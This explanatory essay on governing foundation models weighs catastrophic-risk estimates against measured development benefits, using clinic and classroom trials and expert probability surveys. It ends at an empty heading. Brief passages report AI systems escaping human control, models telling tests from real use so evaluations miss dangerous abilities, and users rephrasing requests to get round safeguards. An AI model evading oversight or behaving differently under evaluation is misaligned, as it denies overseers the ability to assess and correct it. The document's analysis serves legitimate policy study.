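# Weighing rare catastrophic risks from foundation models against their near-term benefits

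## Rare severe harms, near-term gains and why the choice is hard

A foundation model is a large, broadly trained AI model that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Such models bring gains in health, education, agriculture and science now, but they also carry some chance of harm on a very large scale. A government that decides when and how the public may use them has to weigh the gains against that risk. The gains come year by year, in amounts that someone could at least try to count. The harm may never happen, but a single event could cancel many years of gains.

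Experts disagree about whether catastrophes from foundation models are unlikely, although writers on the subject often call them "low-probability, high-impact" events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers as split over whether AI systems could escape human control. Some find the idea implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad the outcome would be. Some experts put the chance of some AI catastrophes above one in ten. It is therefore safest to use "rare" to mean only that no such catastrophe has happened so far, not as an estimate of how likely one is.

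### Foundation models and task-specific AI

To make a foundation model, a developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text, images, code or other data. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, which set the strengths of the connections inside the network, until the network's outputs fit the patterns in the data. The developer then refines the model for conversation, programming or other work, and other firms build products on it. The usual term for these models in laws and official reports is general-purpose AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few firms do it.

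Task-specific AI does one defined job, such as reading mammograms or forecasting crop failure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts (the UN Panel), finds that such tools deliver measurable benefits where the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution can deploy the tool deliberately. They are also easier to govern than foundation models. A regulator can test a mammogram reader on scans with known diagnoses and count the missed tumours and false alarms, but cannot test every use of a foundation model because nobody can list them all.

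The line between foundation models and task-specific tools is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt it to many different problems. The distinction still matters, because a benefit should count in a decision about a foundation model only if that model produces it. Much of the well-measured gain so far comes from task-specific tools, which a government could keep in use while holding a foundation model back.

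A foundation model's benefits and dangers are hard to separate because they come from the same abilities. A model that writes working software can also write malware. A model that helps a vaccine researcher rescue a failed experiment can also help someone who is growing a pathogen to cause harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch them, but users sometimes get around these safeguards by rephrasing. Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the model afterward.

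### Routes to catastrophe

Four routes come up most often.

- Biological or chemical misuse: a model gives someone the instructions and laboratory advice to make a weapon that they could not have made alone.
- Cyberattack on infrastructure: attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws in the software behind power grids, hospitals or banks faster than defenders can repair them.
- Loss of control: autonomous AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.
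- Slow social breakdown: fabricated media, mass persuasion and over-reliance on AI wear away people's ability to agree on facts and run their institutions, with no single moment of disaster.

The evidence for rare severe harms is uneven. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, though these are far less severe than an attack that disables a country. On biological weapons, the UN Panel reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. They call the step from weakened individual judgement to society-wide damage highly speculative.

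Any of these routes could lead to a *catastrophic* outcome, meaning mass deaths or comparable economic and social damage. Lawmakers and companies each set their own threshold for what counts as catastrophic. An *existential* risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, a chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, was catastrophic by any definition but not existential, because humanity recovered.

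The arguments for preventing extinction differ from those for preventing smaller catastrophes. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and some philosophers give that loss enormous weight. The case for preventing a disaster on the scale of the 1918 influenza pandemic doesn't depend on any view about future generations, because the harm to people alive today is reason enough to care. Someone who regards extinction as fantasy still has to decide what to do about the smaller catastrophes.

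### Some terms

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A cyclist is right to worry more about colliding with a lorry than about getting a puncture, even though punctures are far more common.

A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible outcome, and its *tail* is the part that covers the rare, extreme ones. Most train delays last a few minutes, for example, but the tail includes the rare delay that lasts all night. A tail is fat when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they grow larger. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while book sales have a fat one, since one title can outsell thousands of others combined. When the tail is fat, a long run of ordinary years gives little reassurance about how bad the worst year could be.

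*Expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

Suppose a phone owner has a 10 per cent chance each year of a cracked screen, which costs €100 to repair, and a 1 per cent chance of losing the phone, which costs €600 to replace. The expected loss is €10 plus €6, or €16 a year. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths has an expected loss of ten deaths, the same as an accident certain to kill ten people. One of the main disputes is whether a government should treat these two prospects as equally bad.

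*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A lock-picking manual adds little to the risk of burglary in a town where the public library has lent out the same manual for years. For AI, researchers try to measure marginal risk with "uplift studies", in which one group attempts a task with an AI system and another with, for example, only internet access. The result depends heavily on the comparison, since a new model may add much to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what last year's models offer. For weapons, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the law and international treaties also restrict what researchers may try, so they often substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how far the results apply to weapons.

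All of this assumes that somebody can supply the probabilities. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Someone about to share a flat with a stranger, for example, can list unpaid rent, loud music and a kitchen fire, but would have to invent the odds of each. Experts do offer probabilities for AI catastrophes, but there is no count of past cases to check them against, so a policymaker has to decide whether such a number is a probability or only a strongly held opinion. If it is only an opinion, the expected-loss formula has no reliable input, and the decision needs another kind of rule.

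### The evidence dilemma

More research would help, but waiting for it has consequences too. Two groups of scientists described this problem in 2026, and both called it the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN Panel puts more stress on timing, warning that the evidence policymakers need for consequential decisions may come too late to inform them.

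The first wording gives a drawback for each side. Acting early is not the obvious answer, though the second wording, read alone, could make it seem so. A rule that legislators write for one generation of models can fail to cover the dangers of the next and still be hard to repeal, and in the meantime it may delay useful products.

Evidence lags for several reasons. Developers do not share everything they know about their models. Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. The models also change quickly. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, during a year spent testing one model, the leading systems would become able to handle tasks about three to eight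 times as long.

The UN Panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Monitoring should work well for frequent, individually small harms, such as bad medical advice, because cases accumulate and developers can correct the model. It works badly for a harm that might happen once and kill millions, because developers would have no clear evidence of it beforehand.

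Both groups have official backing. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition, which drew on more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on the drafts, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. They covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and used only evidence from before December 2025.

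The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, usually cited as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Each year the members must give the Assembly a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the first of which was the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. It covers opportunities as well as risks, but the mandate excludes military uses, so it offers no guidance on AI in state weapons programmes.

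The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because their members overlap and draw on much of the same research. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the first and are members of the second. The UN Panel also cites the earlier report when it sets out the dilemma.

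Neither group estimates the probability of catastrophic harm, which may be the number policymakers most want. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) released with the *Preliminary Report*, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Both groups also refrain, by design, from recommending policies, and leave governments to weigh the evidence they assemble.

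### The licensing example

An invented case makes the weighing concrete. Its numbers describe no real model.

Suppose a government must decide whether to license a new foundation model for general release now or after one more year of testing. Waiting would forfeit the 20,000 lives that a year of use in clinics would save. A misuse catastrophe, in which someone used the model to cause mass death, would kill 10 million people, roughly one in every 800 now alive, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

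The probability that releasing the model now would lead to the catastrophe is also unknown, as is how far the extra year of testing would lower it. Testing helps only if the testers find a real weakness and the developer repairs it, or if the government refuses the licence. A year of tests might find nothing because the model has no such weakness or because the testers looked in the wrong place.

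The case also leaves out many complications of real decisions. It counts only deaths, and it counts every death equally. It assumes that clinics have no other way to save the same patients; if a task-specific tool could save many of them, the delay would lead to fewer deaths. It also assumes that no rival abroad releases an equally capable model in the meantime; if one did, the delay would achieve less.

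Even in this simplified case, the government faces an uncomfortable choice between licensing the model now and waiting a year. If it waits, 20,000 people will die whom the model would have saved, and it will probably never know whether waiting prevented anything. If it licenses the model now, it saves those people but accepts a risk of 10 million deaths, and nobody can say with confidence how likely that is.

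## What foundation models contribute to sustainable development, and how well it is measured

The figure of 20,000 lives in the licensing example is invented. Real estimates of AI's benefits deserve as much scrutiny as estimates of its dangers, because overestimating a model's benefits would make a government too reluctant to take precautions, and underestimating them would make it too willing.

Many claims about these gains refer to the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. The 17 goals include 169 targets, ranging from ending extreme poverty to reducing marine pollution.

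### The 80 per cent claim

The United Nations claims on its web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI could advance "around 80%" of the Sustainable Development Goals. The figure probably comes from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), which counted targets, not goals. It found published evidence that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets (79 per cent) and hinder 59 (35 per cent), though people quote the second result much less often. The two counts add up to 193, so at least 24 targets are in both groups. The target on extreme poverty is in both because satellite images can help agencies find poor areas, but AI may also lead employers to demand qualifications that poor people lack.

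The ten authors acted as the experts, dividing the goals among themselves, searching the literature and discussing each goal with a reviewer from the team until they agreed. One published study was enough to count a target as helped or hindered. In an earlier draft, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019), they had counted 128 targets helped and 58 hindered, so the totals depended somewhat on their judgement. When they gave weaker evidence less weight in the final version, the share of targets helped fell from 79 to 71 per cent and the share hindered from 35 to 23 per cent. They warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results, and that harms may take longer to discover.

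Even a perfect count would not measure the size of the gains. Software that detects oil spills counts as help with marine pollution however many spills it prevents. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) also points out that researchers tend to study AI's effect on one goal at a time. They can therefore miss that a health gain comes with higher carbon emissions.

The count is also a poor guide to foundation models. Vinuesa and colleagues published it in January 2020, before ChatGPT, and their definition of AI included weather forecasting and face recognition. To find out what a foundation model adds, policymakers need studies comparing people who use one with people who do not.

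### Clinics in Kenya and Rwanda

One of the largest such studies took place in 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma, instead of a doctor. A tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o according to Michigan Public (2026), checks the officers' notes as they type and warns them of possible mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

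Treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main measure, occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool made patients healthier, although a small benefit remains possible and a large one is unlikely.

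Expert reviewers found that the odds of an officer's treatment plan being appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, which cost four US cents per patient. Better plans did not clearly lead to better health, perhaps partly because officers often disregarded the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent.

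Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a difference harder to detect. They report that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions. Few trials of medical software are that large, which is part of the reason effects on survival remain unproven.

The results of an earlier study at the same company look more impressive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. According to Devex, OpenAI and Penda Health published the study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. Its results are compatible with the later trial's, because many patients recover despite a mistake and good care does not cure everyone. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the later trial who also sits on the UN Panel, said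 in comments published by Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable patient benefit is "much more challenging".

The UN Panel nevertheless writes that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes", citing a preprint on learning effects from the tool rather than the randomised trial. On Rwanda, it reports that health workers responded positively to an application that supports them in Kinyarwanda, the national language. That is encouraging, but it does not show that patients' health improved. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record consultations by Rwandan community health workers and assess whether language models could help with their decisions. An observational study like this can show that the advice is useful, but cannot establish that it causes patients to recover.

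### Classrooms in Türkiye and Sierra Leone

In education, the choice of measure can make a loss look like a gain. The UN Panel describes a randomised experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Türkiye practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, or without AI. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and the tutoring group 127 per cent higher. In a later assessment, however, the pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, because they had completed the exercises without learning the mathematics. The UN Panel credits the tutoring version with reducing this harm, a much smaller benefit than its practice scores suggested.

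Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a better result from a low-income country, Sierra Leone. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used a guided version of Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons, while the rest continued as normal. Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) more than in the others. A gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 up about ten places. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 100.

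Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The number of years is large partly because typical progress is slow, with the conversion implying that pupils normally advance by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

Google and an organisation called Fab AI tested Google's own product, but they registered their plan beforehand, which leaves less room to select favourable results. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the 12 schools had government support and the teachers received training. The trial compared the product with ordinary lessons, so it cannot show whether simpler mathematics software would have done as well.

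Many other trials are small and involve university students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes one with 77 dental students in Cyprus and another with 95 undergraduates who reviewed construction engineering. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of studies on mathematics learning, finds that generative AI may help, particularly as part of regular teaching, and calls for more rigorous research.

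### Food aid and laboratory science

Early-warning systems for food aid combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions to predict where people will go hungry, so that aid agencies can send cash or food before families run out. The UN Panel reports that such programmes across 12 countries improved the variety and number of meals, and that fewer households skipped meals or sold possessions to cope, but it gives no effect sizes. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI rather than the cash. To separate them, researchers would have to compare payments triggered by an AI forecast with equal payments triggered by an older forecasting method.

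Claims about science need similar care. The UN Panel writes in its summary that "self-driving" chemistry laboratories, in which AI systems choose and run experiments, have made materials discovery more than ten times as fast. Its detailed finding later in the document is that these laboratories produce more than ten times as much data, which does not necessarily mean that they discover useful materials ten times as fast.

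### Specialised tools and general models

Some of the UN Panel's examples fit its finding that the well-measured gains come from task-specific tools. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and clinics treated those who needed it. But the products in the examples from Kenya, Rwanda and Türkiye use generative AI. Their developers adapted a general model to a particular use by adding instructions, restrictions and a suitable interface. The evidence therefore supports designing AI for particular uses, but does not show that foundation models are unnecessary for development.

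This evidence does suggest that limits on the most capable models may hold back sustainable development less than people assume. A one-year delay to a new model would not interrupt the specialised tools or AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, a model well behind today's best. More capable advice would also have done little for patients whose clinical officers ignored the advice they already had. The relevant benefit in a licensing decision is the marginal benefit, meaning what the new model adds to existing tools. This is the counterpart of marginal risk, and a fair comparison measures both against the same baseline.

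There is also a serious case for using general models where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The patients in their trial had fevers, skin complaints, stomach problems, high blood pressure and many other conditions, often several at once. A general model can offer some help with all of these, while a separate tool for each condition, tested in each local language, would take data and money that few poor countries have.

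Specialised tools also have better evidence behind them because they are easier to evaluate. For a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care, Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which outcome to test. The best-measured gains are therefore not necessarily the largest. Trials of older models also cannot show what newer ones could do, especially in research, where greater ability might matter more than in a routine consultation.

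Models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt, strengthen this case. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, further trained a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), two Nigerian physicians rated the adapted model's answers 4.9 per cent higher overall than the original's. The researchers work for HelpMum, and good written answers do not prove that mothers are healthier. But the small improvement suggests that most of the quality came from the original model, which HelpMum did not have to build.

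Open weights also let a clinic keep patient records on its own computers and rely on the model without fear of losing access to it. But they let other users remove the model's safeguards, so a decision to release weights needs its own risk assessment.

### Languages, connections and skills

A general model can be available in a country but of little use there, because AI models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The UN Panel cites machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Evaluations can miss such errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) observes that researchers often test health advice only in English and in well-resourced settings.

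About a quarter of the world's population is offline. The UN Panel reports that around a third of teachers had used AI as of 2024, and that about 40 per cent had received training in it. Eye screening in India prevented blindness because a network of clinics was ready to treat the people the screening identified. A licence to use a model does not provide internet connections, trained staff or follow-up care. Where these are missing, spending money on them may bring larger gains than earlier access to a better model.

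### Productivity and environmental costs

Forecasts of the wider economic gains vary widely. The lowest that the UN Panel cites, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 1 per cent over ten years. Intermediate forecasts put the gain in gross domestic product at 5 to 7 per cent over the same period. In one scenario with full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Averaging these figures would make no sense, because they measure different things and the last one assumes that machines can do nearly all work.

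The UN Panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, whose median forecast for the United States was about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. The Panel calls this figure AI's contribution to productivity in its main text, but in a footnote calls it total productivity growth, which would also include gains from sources other than AI.

Studies find that AI speeds up well-defined writing, coding and consulting tasks, but it is less clear whether these gains add up across an economy. Firms may first have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, much as factories had to redesign their layouts before electric motors made them more productive. Most of the evidence also comes from rich countries and large firms, and the UN Panel cautions that it may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Even a large rise in national output could do little for the development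 goals if most of it went to the owners of a few technology companies.

Assessments of AI's contribution to sustainable development should also include its environmental harms. AI uses electricity and water, adds to emissions and creates demand for scarce minerals and, later, electronic waste. The UN Panel reports that these burdens are growing and fall disproportionately on the global South, but it gives no totals. Vinuesa and colleagues cited estimates that information and communications technology, which includes far more than AI, could use up to 20 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030, up from about 1 per cent when they wrote. For a single licence, the relevant figure is the extra resources the new model would use, which depends on whether people switch to it from an older model or use it for new tasks.

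### The cost of delay

If a government holds a model back for a year, the *cost of delay* is the benefit that people lose for good. It excludes benefits they still receive in full later.

A patient who dies during the delay cannot benefit from next year's licence, so the loss is permanent. A pupil who would have learned fractions with an AI tutor this year may learn them next year instead, unless she has left school by then. In many cases, part of the benefit is lost and the rest is only postponed. If researchers find a better battery material a year late, the world still gets the material but loses a year of using it. If a government keeps extending a delay, the postponed benefits will gradually be lost too.

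When clinics adopt a model slowly, a year's delay loses more lives than the model would have saved in its first year, because every later stage of adoption also starts late. Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives in its first year, 12,000 in its second and 20,000 in every year after that. If it starts a year late, 5,000 fewer people survive in the first year, 7,000 fewer in the second and 8,000 fewer in the third. The total is 20,000, a full year's benefit at the final level of use. Clinics can reduce this loss if they use the waiting time to install computers and train staff on an existing model, so that adoption goes faster once the new one is licensed.

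In the licensing example, all 20,000 deaths count as harm from delay, and they form one side of the later break-even calculation. In the Kenyan trial, six of the roughly 9,700 patients died. At that rate, a tool that prevented one in ten deaths, which the trial did not show, would have to assist with more than 300 million consultations a year to save 20,000 lives.

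## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and whether policy can rely on them

The government in the licensing example knows the losses a year's delay would cause, but it also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is. Since there are no past AI catastrophes to count, researchers ask experts for estimates. The answers range from a small fraction of 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent, partly because experts disagree and partly because researchers ask them about different events over different periods.

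### The Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk they rated, experts split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

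The study defined catastrophic harm as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A cyberattack could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

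The experts first assumed that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Among the five risks they rated most severe, the average estimates ranged from 12.8 per cent for false information to 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design.

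The experts then estimated the risks again, assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent, while inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, were each at 11 per cent. The danger that competing developers will release unsafe systems fell further, from about 17 to 7 per cent. No risk fell below 5 per cent. The researchers described the efforts to reduce risk only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

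With 18 risks of 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10 per cent if all 18 were the same event under different names, and about 85 per cent if they were independent. The true figure could lie anywhere between these, because the categories overlap (an AI-designed pathogen fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities) and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

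The figures may also be too high. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and they rated the risks closest to their own work. The researchers invited 826 people through their database and through colleagues, but only about one in five completed the survey, and the most worried may have been the most willing to do so. The results are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

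### Surveys of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. That is roughly 800 million people, or 800 times the threshold in the Delphi study. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also define catastrophic risk using about a tenth of the world's population, but they count everyone affected, not only those who die.

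The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) about two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, those estimates rise to 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. This is true for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

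The same survey included a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent. A forecaster can consistently expect a serious AI accident and think it unlikely that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

An earlier tournament shows how easily people can quote different numbers from the same source. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about human extinction and other disasters, and had them spend months trying to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite a roughly 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI this century, which was the AI experts' median. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent. According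 to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

AI researchers tend to give higher figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a survey from December 2024 in which the researchers' median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 per cent. A quarter said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 25 per cent or more.

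The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

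In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and the estimate rose to 1.25 per cent. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers also made their models' safeguards harder to get around and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate then applied, though some might instead have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought.

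### Numbers from individuals

Estimates from well-known individuals attract more attention than surveys. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that on 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed among lawmakers, investors and the public.

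The Irish Times soon changed the meaning of Hubinger's figure by reporting a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2030. The newspaper appears to have combined his figure with a deadline from his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had written in a post announcing his resignation that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, is more tentative. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as calling 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the figure at 10 to 25 per cent, according to eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate*, which attributes it to a podcast interview and gives no deadline. (People in the field write "p(doom)" for the probability of an AI catastrophe, often without defining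 the catastrophe.)

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. But she told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and in her book *Prophecy* she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that "we are clueless".

The main estimates concern different outcomes and periods:

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
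|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, panel average | One AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
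| 2022 tournament, medians | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Hubinger thinks a worse outcome is more likely, and within a shorter period, than the milder one the institute's median expert forecasts, even when that expert assumes rapid progress.

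The licensing decision requires an estimate of the chance that releasing one particular model, now or after a year of testing, would lead to 10 million deaths. None of these figures provides that, because the Delphi figures include much smaller disasters and the institute's 10 per cent threshold excludes a disaster that kills 10 million.

### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any probability of extinction from AI. They start from the principle that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that a number provides one only if it comes from a sound method. If two writers announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten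 years, readers would ask for the evidence.

A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing for extinction from AI. They republished the essay under that title in AI as Normal Technology in October 2026, with a preface in which they call today's estimates no more rigorous than earlier ones. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

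### No comparable cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a *reference class*. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

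Defenders of forecasting answer that many important events have no obvious reference class, but forecasters can still say something useful about them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But wars have many precedents, and one good forecast proves little. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, but argue that extinction from AI is much further from anything that has happened before.

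Expert probabilities are easier to defend for smaller catastrophes. Epidemics and cyberattacks have happened before, so a forecaster can start from how often they occur and then estimate how much AI changes that. The second step still requires judgement, but less than estimating the chance of extinction without past cases to start from.

### No accepted theory

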